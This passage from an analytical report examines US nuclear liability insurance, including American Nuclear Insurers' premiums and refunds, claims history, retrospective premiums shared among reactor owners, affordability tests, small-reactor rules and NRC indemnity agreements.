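| Reactors at the site | Average premium, 2019 | Rate on line | Premium per reactor |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | $987,000 | 0.22 percent | $987,000 |
| Two | $1.5 million | 0.33 percent | $750,000 |
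| Three | $1.9 million | 0.42 percent | $633,000 |

By 2025 the average premium for a one-reactor site had risen to about $1.1 million, according to the NRC, and the limit had risen to $500 million. Operators were paying more because they were buying more cover, at the same rate on line of 0.22 percent. The average premium in 2025 for all sites, including those with more than one reactor, was about $1.5 million.

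ANI says it discounts premiums for extra reactors because they share one limit. This is only partly convincing, because two similar reactors are about twice as likely as one to have an accident, and the chance that both will have separate accidents and draw on the same limit is tiny. If premiums covered only expected losses, insuring the second reactor should therefore cost almost as much as insuring the first.

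The discount for additional reactors makes more sense if much of the premium pays for something other than the likelihood of an accident. The three averages are close to what ANI would collect if it charged about $500,000 per site plus $500,000 per reactor, which would total $1 million for one reactor, $1.5 million for two and $2 million for three. The site charge could cover inspections and compensate members for putting $450 million at risk, neither of which doubles when a second reactor opens. This is only one way to read three averages from different sites, but it suggests that perhaps half of a single reactor's premium has little to do with how likely it is to have an accident.

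ANI refunds part of each premium after ten years, and the amount depends on the claims record of the industry as a whole. The refund comes from a reserve fund under the Industry Credit Rating Plan. ANI puts about 75 percent of each premium into the fund and can spend it only on claims and the cost of handling them. The other 25 percent pays for administration, engineering, taxes, brokers' commissions and profit.

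The refunds have varied widely. The amounts below, from Arceneaux and colleagues, cover all policies in the plan, including those for suppliers and workers.

| Year of premium | Premiums paid | Refund ten years later | Share returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1981 | $27.5 million | $13.6 million | 49.6 percent |
| 1989 | $71.1 million | $11.5 million | 16.1 percent |
| 1998 | $41.4 million | $19.2 million | 46.2 percent |
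| 2008 | $76.0 million | $53.2 million | 70.0 percent |
| All years, 1957 to 2008 | $1.68 billion | $782 million | 46.5 percent |

If American Nuclear Insurers refunds the same share of 2019 premiums as it did of 2008 premiums, the highest share in the published record, a one-reactor site that paid $987,000 will get back about $691,000 in 2029. Its net cost will be about $296,000, or 0.07 percent of the coverage. At the average refund rate for 1957 to 2008, the net cost would be about $528,000.

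The lower figure understates the operator's cost, because the operator loses the use of its money for ten years. ANI's members and their reinsurers keep the investment income from the reserve, which provides around half of what they earn from insuring these risks. If the operator could have earned 4 percent a year on the money, a refund of $691,000 after ten years is worth about $467,000 when it pays the premium, so its real cost is about $520,000.

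The plan lets ANI charge a cautious premium when it has too little data to know the right price, then return much of the excess if the expected claims do not come. Its average premium can therefore turn out roughly fair even if its original estimate of the risk was poor.

But the refund does little to reward an individual operator for being careful. If one plant avoids a $10 million claim, the saving goes into a fund that benefits every policyholder. The plant may get a premium credit for a good operating history, but most of the saving goes to others.

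### Sixty years of claims, mostly without accidents

ANI recorded 243 incidents from 1957 to 2018 across all its nuclear liability policies. It spent about $371 million investigating and defending claims from them, nearly two and a half times what it paid in damages and settlements. That implies damages and settlements of about $150 million and a total of roughly $520 million. Three Mile Island accounts for about $71 million, or 14 percent, of that total.

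The Congressional Research Service (2018) gives a much higher figure for damage payments from Three Mile Island, about $151 million. ANI's figures imply almost exactly that amount in damages for all 243 incidents combined, so the $151 million is probably the industry's total and not the cost of one accident.

ANI has had claims from only one significant nuclear accident, Three Mile Island. Most claims have come from workers, or from neighbours who blamed an illness or a loss in property value on the small releases from plants in normal operation. These lawsuits multiplied after 1979. Arceneaux and colleagues attribute the increase to publicity about the accident and to the Karen Silkwood case, in which a jury awarded punitive damages against the nuclear company Kerr-McGee. ANI spent about $291 million handling ten class actions, 78 percent of its total spending on investigation and defence.

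ANI also found no relationship between the amount of radiation behind a claim and the cost of defending it. A plant with tiny releases could be as expensive to defend as one with larger releases if its neighbors hired a determined lawyer. This helps explain why the engineers care so much about monitoring and records.

Legal costs also matter to the public because they come out of the same limit as compensation. If ANI spent $50 million defending claims against one site, only $450 million of that site's $500 million limit would be left for any later accident. ANI can restore the limit and has generally done so, but it does not have to.

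The $520 million in claims is about 21 percent of the $2.52 billion in premiums that ANI collected from 1957 to 2017, before refunds. After refunds, insurers kept about $900 million of the premiums from 1957 to 2008, and the claims are 58 percent of that. The second percentage is rough because some of the claims came after 2008 and the insurers also had investment income. Still, the refunds seem to have removed much of what would otherwise have been a very large overcharge.

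One severe accident would greatly change this record. ANI collected about $113 million in premiums under the plan in 2017, so a complete loss at one site would have used up four years of premiums from every policyholder in the country.

### Do the premiums track the risk of an accident?

Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that American Nuclear Insurers has estimated the danger from reactors well on average and can tell safer reactors from more dangerous ones. Nuclear power is one of his main examples. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in the idea that insurers can judge unfamiliar risks.

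For the average, Trout cites a 1981 study that used premiums to infer the accident rate that insurers seemed to expect. The study estimated serious damage to a reactor core about once in 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). The government's best-known estimate at the time, from the Rasmussen Report of 1975, was once in 20,000 reactor-years. Trout adds that a 1992 review of actual accidents showed that the insurers' figure was more accurate.

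*Design, Costs, and Acceptability of an Electric Utility Self-Insurance Pool*, a 1981 study that Chernick, Fairley and colleagues prepared for the NRC, examined whether utilities could form their own pool to guarantee the money for decommissioning nuclear plants. They needed an accident rate, and premiums were a reasonable place to look for one. But the resulting rate depends heavily on what one assumes the premium pays for.

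The simplest way to infer an accident rate from ANI's 2019 figures is to assume that a one-reactor site's whole premium goes toward accidents that use up the whole policy. Dividing the $450 million policy limit by the $987,000 annual premium implies one such accident every 456 years, close to the 1981 result. The next table changes the assumptions one at a time to show how heavily the result depends on them.

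| Assumption | Yearly amount for accidents | Cost of an accident | Implied frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole premium, and an accident uses half the limit | $987,000 | $225 million | 1 in 228 years |
| Whole premium, and an accident uses the full limit | $987,000 | $450 million | 1 in 456 years |
| Premium after a 70 percent refund, full limit | $296,000 | $450 million | 1 in 1,520 years |
| As in the row above, but only 14 percent of the money is for accidents | $40,000 | $450 million | 1 in 11,000 years |

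Each of these assumptions has some basis. Three Mile Island used at most about half of the available cover, refunds are a normal part of the price, and that accident accounts for 14 percent of all the money ANI has paid out. But the highest frequency in the table is nearly 50 times the lowest, about the same as the gap between the insurers' supposed estimate and the Rasmussen Report's. A premium alone is therefore not enough to tell which of those two estimates ANI's underwriters believed.

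The estimate of 1 in 400 was still sensible in 1981. American reactors had run for only several hundred reactor-years and had already suffered one partial meltdown, at Three Mile Island, which would have been very unlikely if the true rate were 1 in 20,000. The study appeared two years after that accident, so the insurers may have adjusted their premiums in response. But prices rose only modestly after the accident, so the insurers had probably been charging similar amounts before it.

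A rate of 1 in 400 per reactor-year is much too high for today's reactors. About 100 power reactors have operated in the United States in a typical year since 1990, or roughly 3,500 reactor-years in total, and none has had a core-damage accident. At a rate of 1 in 400, there should have been almost nine. Either reactors have become much safer or the original estimate was too pessimistic. The record does not prove that the Rasmussen Report was right, since a rate of 1 in 2,000 could also quite easily have produced no accidents in that time.

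ANI's price before refunds does not seem to track that risk closely. The simplest calculation still gives about one accident in 456 years, despite four decades of safer operation. The refunds do reflect some of that improvement, since ANI returned half of the 1981 premiums and 70 percent of those from 2008. But ANI made those refunds after it had seen the claims, so they are weak evidence of how well it had predicted them.

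Trout's evidence about individual reactors is more relevant to whether ANI can tell good operators from bad. Citing research by Gudgel, Trout reports that ANI's engineering rating factor correlates with NRC reports and with INPO's safety index, even though INPO usually keeps the index private. This is good evidence that the surcharges are not arbitrary. It is weaker evidence that ANI has discovered anything for itself, because its engineers read the NRC's evaluations and, when they can get them, INPO's. The correlation may only mean that ANI follows their judgments.

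He also notes that ANI's members have kept more of the risk over time, which he takes as a sign of growing confidence in their underwriting. That is plausible, especially since they kept all of the 2017 increase. But the pool also changed from many small participants to fewer, larger ones, which can hold more risk whether or not they understand it better. ANI acknowledges that it does not always know its members' reasons.

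There is also reason to expect ANI's prices to be fairly crude. In a competitive market, an insurer that overcharged safe reactors would lose them to a rival that had studied them more closely. ANI has no rival, and its customers must buy the largest policy it sells. The policy limit also caps ANI's losses, so an accident that causes $50 billion of damage costs it no more than one that causes $500 million. ANI therefore has no financial reason to work out which reactor could cause the larger disaster. Trout acknowledges that ANI has a monopoly and that its limit has not grown in real terms.

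This argument has limits, because a full-limit loss would still cost ANI's members hundreds of millions of dollars, which is a good reason to inspect plants and refuse bad ones. ANI also varies its premiums by reactor, although charging every reactor the same, as it does for the workers' policy, would be less work. It probably distinguishes between reactors broadly, mainly by size and location, and adjusts somewhat for how well each one is run, but the evidence does not show that this adjustment is precise.

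Better pricing might not change operators' behaviour much, because the premium is small. A 1,000 MWe reactor at full power produces 24,000 megawatt-hours a day, worth $960,000 at an assumed price of $40 per megawatt-hour. The average premium for a one-reactor site in 2025 was little more than the value of a day's output. Even if ANI doubled the premium for a badly run plant, the increase would be less than the revenue lost in a two-day shutdown.

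Larger payments could have more effect on safety. Dubin and Rothwell's *Preparing for the Improbable* studies the retrospective premiums that fund the secondary layer, which are much larger. It concludes that charging riskier reactors more would make reactors safer than charging every owner the same, as the law does.

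## How do retrospective premiums work, and why does every reactor owe the same?

After an accident that costs more than the damaged plant's own policy covers, ANI divides the excess equally among all the large reactors in the secondary layer, up to $158 million each. A reactor's share does not depend on its size, location or safety record. Congress considered what owners could afford when it set the modern ceiling. The NRC can delay a payment, but it probably cannot lower payments for safer reactors.

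### A $5 billion accident

On 15 July 2026 the maximum retrospective premium was $158,026,000 per reactor for each incident, according to the eCFR. An owner could owe at most $24,714,000 of that per reactor in one calendar year, so a full premium would take seven years to collect at that limit. The full 5 percent surcharge would raise the maximum to about $165.9 million.

The NRC adjusts both limits for inflation at least every five years. It last did so in 2023, so the next change is due by 2028. The yearly limit used to lag behind the total, as Hanson's *Notation Vote Response Sheet* (2021) shows. In 1988 Congress fixed the yearly limit at $10 million with no inflation adjustment, while the total rose with prices. By 1998 the total was $83.9 million, which would have taken nine years to collect. Congress raised the yearly limit to $15 million in 2005 and told the NRC to adjust it for inflation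 from then on.

Suppose an accident leads to $5 billion in claims. The damaged plant's own policy pays the first $500 million. That leaves $4.5 billion, or $47.4 million for each of the 95 participating reactors. This is well below the maximum but nearly twice the yearly limit, so the owners pay over two years:

| | Per reactor | All 95 reactors | Owner of 20 reactors |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | $24.7 million | $2.35 billion | $494 million |
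| Second year | $22.7 million | $2.15 billion | $453 million |
| **Total for this accident** | **$47.4 million** | **$4.5 billion** | **$947 million** |
| Most they could owe for any one accident, with surcharge | $165.9 million | $15.8 billion | $3.3 billion |

After an accident, the owner of the safest reactor in the country pays the same $47.4 million as the owner of the reactor that failed. Each owner's two payments could be only weeks apart, because the annual limit applies to calendar years. For example, an accident in summer might lead to one bill in December and another in January.

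ANI calculates the bills. *Appendix I* in the Code of Federal Regulations reproduces the 1977 form of the policy that governs them. Under that form, the insurers estimate the total loss above the primary layer, including claims they expect but have not yet paid, and give owners at least 60 days to pay their shares. They review the estimate at least once a year, then bill the owners for more or return the excess. They must keep the money separate from their own, and any investment income on it belongs to the owners. The NRC receives summaries of the estimates and calculations.

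Victims' claims may fall due faster than ANI can collect premiums under the yearly limit. If $3.5 billion of the claims in this example came due in the first year, the two layers could supply only about $2.85 billion. The NRC would then have to ask Congress for the missing $650 million, or borrow it from the Treasury if an appropriations act allowed it. Premiums from later years would repay the money with interest.

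The limits apply to each incident, and when an accident damages several reactors, it may be unclear how many incidents have occurred. The Congressional Research Service estimates that if three reactors at one US site released radiation at once, as at Fukushima, the limit of liability would be $47.8 billion. This estimate counts three incidents, for which every participating reactor could owe up to $498 million in total. But under the 1977 policy form, injury or damage from material that two or more reactors release can count as a single "common nuclear occurrence", which would make the limit about $16.3 billion. The statute defines a nuclear incident as "any occurrence" that causes injury or damage, which leaves unclear whether such a release is one incident or three, and no American accident has yet required a court to decide.

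If damages exceed the limit of liability, the industry might have to pay more than the premium, because the statute leaves Congress free to tax the NRC's licensees to cover the rest.

### What operators pay and prove in advance

Operators pay very little for the secondary layer before an accident. In 2019 ANI charged a flat $30,000 per reactor, about 0.02 percent of the maximum an operator could then owe for each reactor. The charge paid for administration, including emergency response training, and for ANI's promise to cover a small amount of unpaid premiums.

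ANI can charge so little because the owners keep nearly all the risk. If an accident like the one in the example happened somewhere in the country once a century on average, each reactor's expected cost would be about $474,000 a year. If it happened once every thousand years, the expected cost would be about $47,000 a year. No owner pays this expected cost in advance, so owners have no price that shows what membership in the pool is worth or what it costs them.

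Since the money stays with the owners, the NRC requires evidence every year that they could produce it. Under 10 CFR 140.21, an operator can provide:

- a surety bond, in which another company guarantees payment;
- a letter of credit;
- a revolving credit or term loan arrangement;
- government securities held in escrow;
- a certified financial statement showing that it could raise the money within three months from cash flow, reserves or both;
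- another guarantee that the NRC approves.

An operator that relies on a financial statement pays the NRC a fee of at least $1,000 a year. All these forms of proof concern the company's finances, so a rich company with a badly run reactor can meet the requirement more easily than a poor company with a well-run one.

### What happens if an owner does not pay

ANI covers unpaid premiums first, up to $30 million for one incident and $60 million for more than one, according to the draft report that Hanson approved. ANI can then recover the money from the owner, with interest.

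These amounts have probably not changed since 1977. The policy form from that year gives $23.25 million and $46.5 million, but it applies to only one of the two insurance pools. Both figures are exactly 77.5 percent of today's amounts, which suggests that the two pools together promised $30 million and $60 million. In 1977, $30 million would have covered six full premiums of $5 million, but it would now cover little more than one reactor's payment for a single year.

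Under the 1977 form, the insurers also do not have to cover an owner's unpaid premiums for damage that happens after the owner becomes insolvent or bankrupt, which is when default is most likely. This could matter, since FirstEnergy's generating subsidiary filed for bankruptcy in March 2018 and Pacific Gas and Electric did so in January 2019. The two groups had six reactors between them. A bankrupt company might still be able to pay, especially if its plants were running, but if it did not, ANI would owe nothing under this wording.

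The next backstop is the NRC, which called itself "guarantor of the retrospective premium" when it set up the system in 1977. Congress authorized it to reinsure the premiums and told it to guarantee them if the private money would not arrive on time. But the NRC would need an appropriation or permission to borrow before it could pay, so victims might have to wait for Congress.

The NRC can then recover what it paid. Its agreements with operators may give it a lien, or legal claim, on the reactor, its revenue and the company's other property. The NRC can suspend the operator's licence, and the statute allows agreements under which the operator consents to automatic revocation. The threat of suspension or revocation gives a company that can pay a strong reason to do so, but it is less useful when the company has run out of money, because closing the reactor would cut off the income needed to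 repay the debt.

### Could the owners afford the premiums?

The United States has more private money available for a nuclear accident than any other country, mostly because of this pool. Hanson's draft lists $13.4 billion for the United States in 2020 and $2.8 billion for Germany, which ranks second and is the only other country of the 11 listed with a similar pool. Nearly all the American money consists of reactor owners' promises to pay, so the NRC has repeatedly tested whether they could pay.

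The method comes from Ronald Melicher, a finance professor at the University of Colorado. In 1976 he calculated how premiums of $3 million and $5 million per reactor would affect four utilities, and found that all four could pay without undue strain. The NRC later repeated his analysis with larger amounts. In 1979 it thought $10 million a year was manageable and $20 million marginal. By 1998 it had found that $50 million would have little effect, but that $150 million would be unacceptable for every company it examined.

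The 2021 draft uses the 2018 accounts of eight owners to test the effect of yearly payments of $5 million to $150 million per reactor. It examines earnings per share, return on shareholders' equity, cash flow, and how easily each owner could cover its interest payments. It concludes that owners could afford at most $20 million to $50 million per reactor a year. Above $50 million, smaller owners and those with several reactors might be unable to pay.

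The next table uses the draft's figures to show what share of each owner's 2018 pre-tax earnings two of these payments would have taken. A partly owned reactor counts as a fraction of one.

| Owner | Reactors | Pre-tax earnings, 2018 | Share taken at $20 million per reactor | Share taken at $50 million per reactor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exelon | 17.35 | $2.23 billion | 16 percent | 39 percent |
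| Duke Energy | 9.38 | $3.07 billion | 6 percent | 15 percent |
| Tennessee Valley Authority | 7 | $1.12 billion | 13 percent | 31 percent |
| FirstEnergy | 4 | $1.51 billion | 5 percent | 13 percent |
| Public Service Enterprise Group | 3.10 | $1.86 billion | 3 percent | 8 percent |
| Xcel | 3 | $1.44 billion | 4 percent | 10 percent |
| Pacific Gas and Electric | 2 | Loss of $10.13 billion | – | – |
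| Evergy | 0.90 | $600 million | 3 percent | 8 percent |

Exelon had the highest revenue of the eight companies and would have lost the largest share of its earnings, because it owned so many reactors relative to its profits. Evergy, which had the lowest revenue, would have lost a smaller share than almost any of the others.

In 1998, the NRC found that paying $50 million a year, about $78 million in 2019 dollars, would do owners little harm. The 2020 analysis concluded that owners could afford no more than $50 million. The two analyses used different samples, so owners' finances may not have weakened as much as the figures suggest, but the results give little reason to assume that owners can pay ever larger premiums as the industry consolidates.

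Even the later result may be too optimistic, because it assumes a normal year apart from the premium. An accident large enough to trigger premiums might also lead the NRC to shut similar reactors for inspection. Owners would then lose revenue just as the premiums came due, and lenders might be reluctant to help. Exelon's figures are also out of date, because the company separated its reactors from its regulated utilities in 2022. Constellation now owns the reactors and can't draw on those utilities' earnings.

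The yearly limit is the system's main protection against this problem. At $24.7 million, it is near the bottom of the draft's range of affordable amounts. Raising the limit would get money to victims sooner. The NRC once recommended that Congress consider a limit of $20 million, partly because it expected closures to leave fewer reactors contributing each year. Congress set the limit at $15 million in 2005.

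### Can the NRC charge a safer reactor less?

Under section 2210(b) of the U.S. Code, the NRC may consider a reactor's size, location and hazard only when it sets primary cover. Congress listed no similar factors for retrospective premiums.

There is still an argument that the NRC could vary them. Congress set a maximum premium, which is different from requiring every reactor to have the same one. It also said that an owner must not pay more than its "pro rata share" of the claims, without saying whether to measure that share by reactor, by megawatt or by risk. The 1977 policy could accommodate unequal premiums too. Its formula for each reactor's bill is:

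bill = excess losses × (this reactor's maximum premium ÷ the sum of all reactors' maximum premiums)

Because all 95 reactors have the same maximum, each pays 1/95 of the loss. If the NRC set one reactor's maximum at $150 million and another's at $75 million, the first would automatically pay twice as much as the second after any accident.

The stronger argument is that Congress did not intend to give the NRC this power. Congress listed two situations in which the NRC may charge less than the standard yearly amount, and neither concerns a reactor's risk. The NRC may do so in a year with more than one nuclear incident, or when the standard payment would cause undue hardship to an owner of several reactors or to its customers. In both situations, the owner must pay the difference later, with interest. An owner with only one reactor cannot ask for the hardship delay.

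Congress also changed the law in 2005 so that certain groups of small reactors would owe only one premium per group. It probably would not have needed to do that if the NRC could already reduce premiums according to size.

The NRC has never tried to vary the premiums between reactors. Its rule sets the same maximum for every reactor in the layer, and the agency has never needed to use its power to delay payments because no accident has triggered any. When it exempts a closed reactor, it removes the whole obligation rather than charging a lower rate for lower risk.

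Affordability seems to have mattered more than risk from the start. When Congress chose $63 million in 1988, it noted that this was less than a third of the insurance premiums a utility would pay over a reactor's 40-year life, and about half of what it would pay in nuclear waste fees. Neither comparison reflects how likely a reactor is to fail or how much damage it could do.

A flat premium lets owners know their share of any loss in advance, and it keeps them from delaying payments to victims by disputing a risk score. It also avoids charging much more to the owner of the failed reactor, who would be least able to pay.

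Congress has asked for risk-based retrospective premiums once, for suppliers of nuclear equipment. In 2007 it told the Department of Energy to design a formula for how much each supplier would pay into an international compensation fund after certain accidents abroad. The department was still working on the formula in February 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service, and the industry was worried about how it would divide the cost.

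### What small reactors owe

The 2005 rule counts a group of 100 to 300 MWe reactors at one site as a single reactor, so six 120 MWe reactors would together owe at most $165.9 million, including the surcharge. Without the rule, they would owe up to $995.6 million.

The rule makes sense if six small reactors pose about the same total risk as one large one, but it produces some odd results. The table shows the maximum premium before the surcharge for several possible sites.

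| Reactors at the site | Total capacity | Maximum for the site | Maximum per MWe |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of 1,100 MWe | 1,100 MWe | $158 million | $144,000 |
| Four of 300 MWe | 1,200 MWe | $158 million | $132,000 |
| Six of 120 MWe | 720 MWe | $158 million | $219,000 |
| Two of 310 MWe | 620 MWe | $316 million | $510,000 |
| One of 100 MWe | 100 MWe | $158 million | $1.58 million |
| Six of 77 MWe | 462 MWe | Nothing | Nothing |

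Two 310 MWe reactors owe twice as much as four 300 MWe reactors, although they produce about half the electricity. A 100 MWe reactor owes as much as an 1,100 MWe reactor.

The last row describes a design by the company NuScale, in which up to six 77 MWe reactors share one pool of water. Because each is below 100 MWe, none belongs to the secondary layer. One private policy of up to $74 million would cover the whole plant, and federal indemnity would bring the total to $560 million. The plant's owner would owe no retrospective premiums after an accident elsewhere, and other owners would owe none after an accident there.

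Writing for the NRC staff in *United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2021 Report to Congress*, Doane (2021) said that separate treatment could be an issue if an event at several small reactors caused much more harm than an accident at one. She thought it prudent to consider whether the present rules created an "inequity", and said that the NRC could correct any such problem without new legislation. The staff recommended no immediate change. Commissioner Baran voted to approve the report and, in *Notation Vote Response Sheet*, welcomed its attention to plants with several small reactors.

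The statute seems to support Doane's view that the NRC could act alone. Any licensee that must carry the maximum available primary insurance must also join the secondary layer, and the NRC can require that maximum from reactors below 100 MWe. But if it did, six 77 MWe reactors might owe six full premiums, or $948 million, while six 120 MWe reactors would owe only one, or $158 million, because the rule for combining reactors applies only if each has at least 100 MWe. To avoid this, the NRC would need another way to treat the smaller reactors as a single reactor, and it is not clear that the statute provides one.

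This will matter more if small reactors replace large ones. As large reactors leave the pool, the remaining owners pay more for any accident below the maximum. With 80 reactors in the pool instead of 95, each would owe $56.3 million for the $5 billion accident.

### Does a shared bill make operators police one another?

An operator in New York could have to pay for an accident in California, so it has a financial reason to care how the California plant is run. Supporters of shared liability often point to INPO, the safety body the industry founded in 1979 after Three Mile Island. INPO sends teams that include staff from other companies to evaluate each plant, and it reports their findings privately to the operator. Operators have strong reasons to accept these evaluations, because even a company that resents outside inspectors benefits from having the other plants inspected.

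Some evidence suggests that operators take the shared obligation seriously. At a 2002 Senate hearing, a witness for ANI used the example of New York and California to argue that very few utilities would accept joint responsibility for one another's accidents without a limit on liability. ANI had an interest in keeping the limit, but the point is plausible. A company that could owe hundreds of millions of dollars for another operator's mistake has good reason to want that operator inspected.

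The history of INPO is weaker evidence. Congress had created the secondary layer in 1975, four years before the industry founded INPO, and in 1979 an owner could owe only $5 million per reactor. The other owners paid no retrospective premiums after Three Mile Island because the claims never exceeded the primary layer. But the accident showed them that a company could lose a reactor and then face a cleanup costing almost $1 billion. It also threatened the whole industry with stricter regulation and public opposition. The industry would probably have created INPO in response to those dangers even without retrospective premiums.

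A better test would be whether operators watched one another more closely after Congress sharply raised the maximum premium in 1988. Even that would be hard to interpret, because the Chernobyl disaster had happened two years earlier and INPO was becoming more established anyway.

A flat premium can give an owner too little reason to make a worthwhile safety improvement. Suppose a $10 million improvement at one reactor would reduce the secondary layer's expected losses by $50 million. The industry as a whole would gain, but an owner with just one of the 95 reactors would save only 1/95 of the $50 million, or about $526,000. It would lose money on the improvement if this layer's savings were the only benefit. An owner with 20 reactors would save about $10.5 million, just enough to justify the cost.

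The incentive therefore depends heavily on who owns the reactors. Constellation could owe at most about $3.5 billion, more than a fifth of the pool, so it bears a substantial part of any loss its own reactors cause. Consolidation has probably made the flat premium a better incentive than it was when most owners had a few reactors. The number of members would matter in the same way if frontier AI developers formed a pool. With five equal members, each would bear a fifth of every loss.

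Even the owner of a single reactor has other reasons to be careful. A serious accident could destroy a plant worth billions of dollars, and the owner would lose its income from selling electricity. These losses fall mainly on the owner and its property insurer, and they are likely to influence the owner's decisions more than a 1/95 share of the public's claims.

However, they are a poor guide to how much to spend on preventing the worst accidents. A reactor that melts down inside an intact containment building may be a total loss for its owner while doing little damage outside. If the containment also fails, the public's losses could rise by billions of dollars, but the owner's property is already gone. The flat premium adds only a small part of that increase to the owner's bill, and nothing once claims reach the limit of liability. The draft that Hanson approved makes a similar point about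 government indemnity, which can leave an operator with less financial reason to prevent a very large release than a smaller one.

Mutual monitoring could make up for some of this, because inspectors can press an operator to fix a problem that it has little financial reason to fix. They cannot change what the operator owes to the secondary layer. INPO can therefore be useful even if, as Dubin and Rothwell conclude, risk-based premiums would make reactors safer. But setting such premiums would require rating each reactor accurately enough to justify differences of tens of millions of dollars, and a mistaken rating would reward the wrong operator.

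## What does an NRC indemnity agreement promise, and what does the operator pay for it?

In an indemnity agreement, the NRC promises to pay public claims that exceed the operator's own coverage, up to a limit. That limit is now zero for large reactors and about $500 million for most other licensees. Under a rate Congress set in 1957, the operator pays at most $30 a year per megawatt of thermal power, subject to a small minimum. Nobody pays in advance for damage above the limit of liability, and economists' estimates of what that free protection is worth differ by a factor of a hundred.

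### What the contract covers

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Form of indemnity agreement with licensees furnishing insurance policies* is the standard contract for reactors with private insurance. The NRC agrees to "indemnify and hold harmless" the operator and anyone else who may be liable, a group as broad as the one the operator's own insurance protects. The agreement covers all public liability, with the usual exclusions for workers' compensation, war and damage to the plant itself.

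The NRC also agrees to pay for some damage that creates no liability. If an accident contaminates property owned by a company legally responsible for the accident, the NRC pays what the company would have owed if someone else had owned the property. For example, the supplier of a faulty part could recover for its own factory nearby, but the operator could not recover for anything at the reactor site.

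If the operator goes bankrupt or breaks the agreement, the NRC still owes the public what it promised. But it promised to pay only claims above the amount of financial protection the operator is required to have. If an operator let a $55.5 million policy lapse, the NRC would not pay the first $55.5 million of claims under the agreement.

The NRC does fill a gap left by earlier claims. If the insurers had already paid $10 million under the same policy, leaving $45.5 million, the NRC's share of the next accident would start at that amount. The operator must promptly ask its insurers to restore the limit, and if they have not done so within 90 days, the NRC may order the operator to provide the missing cover in another form.

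The agreement normally lasts until the operator has removed all radioactive material from the site, even if the licence ends earlier. The United States has no permanent repository for spent fuel from power reactors, so an agreement can last for decades after a plant closes.

Once the NRC concludes that it will probably have to pay, it can insist on approving every settlement or take over the defence through the Attorney General. This is sensible because an operator that has used up its own cover has little reason to bargain hard over federal money.

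The statute leaves unclear whether three meltdowns at one plant would be one nuclear incident or three. The indemnity agreement defines an incident as any occurrence "or series of occurrences at the location", which suggests that they would count as one. A court would still have to decide whether the statute means the same thing, since a contract cannot change a limit that Congress set.

According to the draft report to Congress that Hanson approved, district courts disagree about when the Act forbids punitive damages, which punish a defendant beyond compensating the victim. The ban may protect every company with an indemnity agreement, or only those whose punitive damages the government would have to pay. The difference matters most for large reactors, which have agreements but almost never qualify for government payments.

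### Who can still draw on federal money

The NRC must indemnify licensees whose required cover is below $560 million. For a licensee that has to carry cover of C, the most it promises for one incident is:

federal indemnity = the smaller of $500 million and ($560 million − C)

A large reactor's required cover, including the secondary layer, exceeds $15 billion, so the second amount is negative and the NRC owes nothing. The table applies the limits in the U.S. Code to other licensees, using the cover required in July 2026.

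| Licensee | Who pays first, and how much | Most the NRC then pays |
|---|---|---|
| Federal agency's reactor | Nobody | $500 million |
| University's teaching reactor | The university, $250,000 | $500 million |
| Typical private reactor of 5 MWt | Insurers, $2.5 million | $500 million |
| 250 MWt reactor with a population factor of 1.2 | Insurers, $55.5 million | $500 million |
| Smaller power reactor at the $74 million ceiling | Insurers, $74 million | $486 million |
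| Plutonium processing and fuel fabrication plant | Insurers, $200 million | $360 million |
| Large reactor | Insurers and reactor owners, more than $15 billion | Nothing |

For a federal agency, the indemnity mostly moves money within the government, because the Treasury would pay the agency's liabilities anyway. The indemnity is essential to a university, because a physics department could not buy hundreds of millions of dollars of insurance. Congress chose to support teaching reactors by exempting them from the financial protection requirement.

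Universities may still have to pay their own lawyers when they settle a claim. Under the Act, the indemnity for nonprofit educational institutions includes legal costs that the NRC approves, but another subsection excludes the indemnified party's expenses from settlements. The NRC reads the two together as barring payment of legal costs connected with a settlement. No court has ruled on this, and Hanson's draft included a request that Congress confirm the NRC's reading.

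Operators of large reactors still have to sign indemnity agreements even though the agreements no longer provide federal money, partly because they contain other obligations, such as repaying the NRC if it covers an owner's unpaid retrospective premium. The form printed in July 2026 still gives the 1988 amounts for the maximum premium and the yearly limit. Operators also agree in it to accept amendments when the rules change, so the old numbers probably have no effect.

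People who live near a small power reactor have much less protection than those near a large one. Under the present cover requirements, the limit of liability for a reactor just below 100 MWe is at most $560 million. At 100 MWe, the limit rises to about $16.3 billion, 29 times as much. The $560 million figure has not changed since 1957.

### When the NRC calls an accident extraordinary

Some terms of the agreement apply only if the NRC declares an extraordinary nuclear occurrence. Congress created this category in 1966 because many states still required victims of a nuclear accident to prove that someone had been at fault. After a declaration, defendants can no longer argue that:

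- they were not negligent, or the victim was;
- the victim knowingly accepted the risk;
- an unforeseeable event or another person caused the accident;
- they have immunity as a charity or a government body;
- the claim is too late, if the victim sues within three years of when they could reasonably have known of the injury and its cause.

Defendants can still argue that a victim failed to take reasonable steps to limit the damage, or caused the accident on purpose. The waivers do not apply to claims by workers at the site who are entitled to workers' compensation, or to claims for punitive damages.

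The last waiver in the list matters because cancer may appear decades after exposure. The NRC's agreement has no final cutoff for this waiver, but some of the insurers' waiver forms printed in the same regulations have one 10 or 20 years after the accident. If a victim fell ill after 25 years, the insurers might be able to use a defence that the NRC had given up.

The NRC makes a declaration only if an accident passes two tests, according to the eCFR. One test requires that somebody outside the site has received, or is at risk of receiving, more than a set dose of radiation, or that the accident has contaminated property outside the site above a set level. The dose thresholds are 20 rem for the whole body, 30 rem for the thyroid and 60 rem for the skin. (A rem is a unit of radiation dose, and an average American receives about 0.6 rem a year from all sources.) For a release from a plant,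 the contamination must cover at least 100 square metres.

The other test concerns harm outside the site. Any one of these findings is enough:

- at least five people have died or gone to hospital within 30 days, with clinical evidence of injury from the accident;
- one person has suffered $2.5 million of damage, or everyone together has suffered $5 million;
- at least 50 people have each suffered $5,000 of damage, and the total is at least $1 million.

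The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, set the dollar amounts in 1968. At the time, it thought an accident was extremely unlikely to cause that much harm without also passing the radiation test. The NRC has not raised the amounts, and inflation has made them much easier to meet, so whether an accident qualifies now depends mostly on the radiation test.

Three Mile Island went against that expectation. The insurers paid $20 million to settle claims for economic losses near the plant, four times the $5 million in the harm test. Some of that might not have counted, but the rule does count financial losses from appropriate protective action, such as leaving home. But the highest dose outside the plant is usually estimated at below 0.1 rem, less than 1/200 of the whole-body threshold. In 1980 the NRC decided that the accident was not an extraordinary nuclear occurrence, so the defendants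 kept all their defences.

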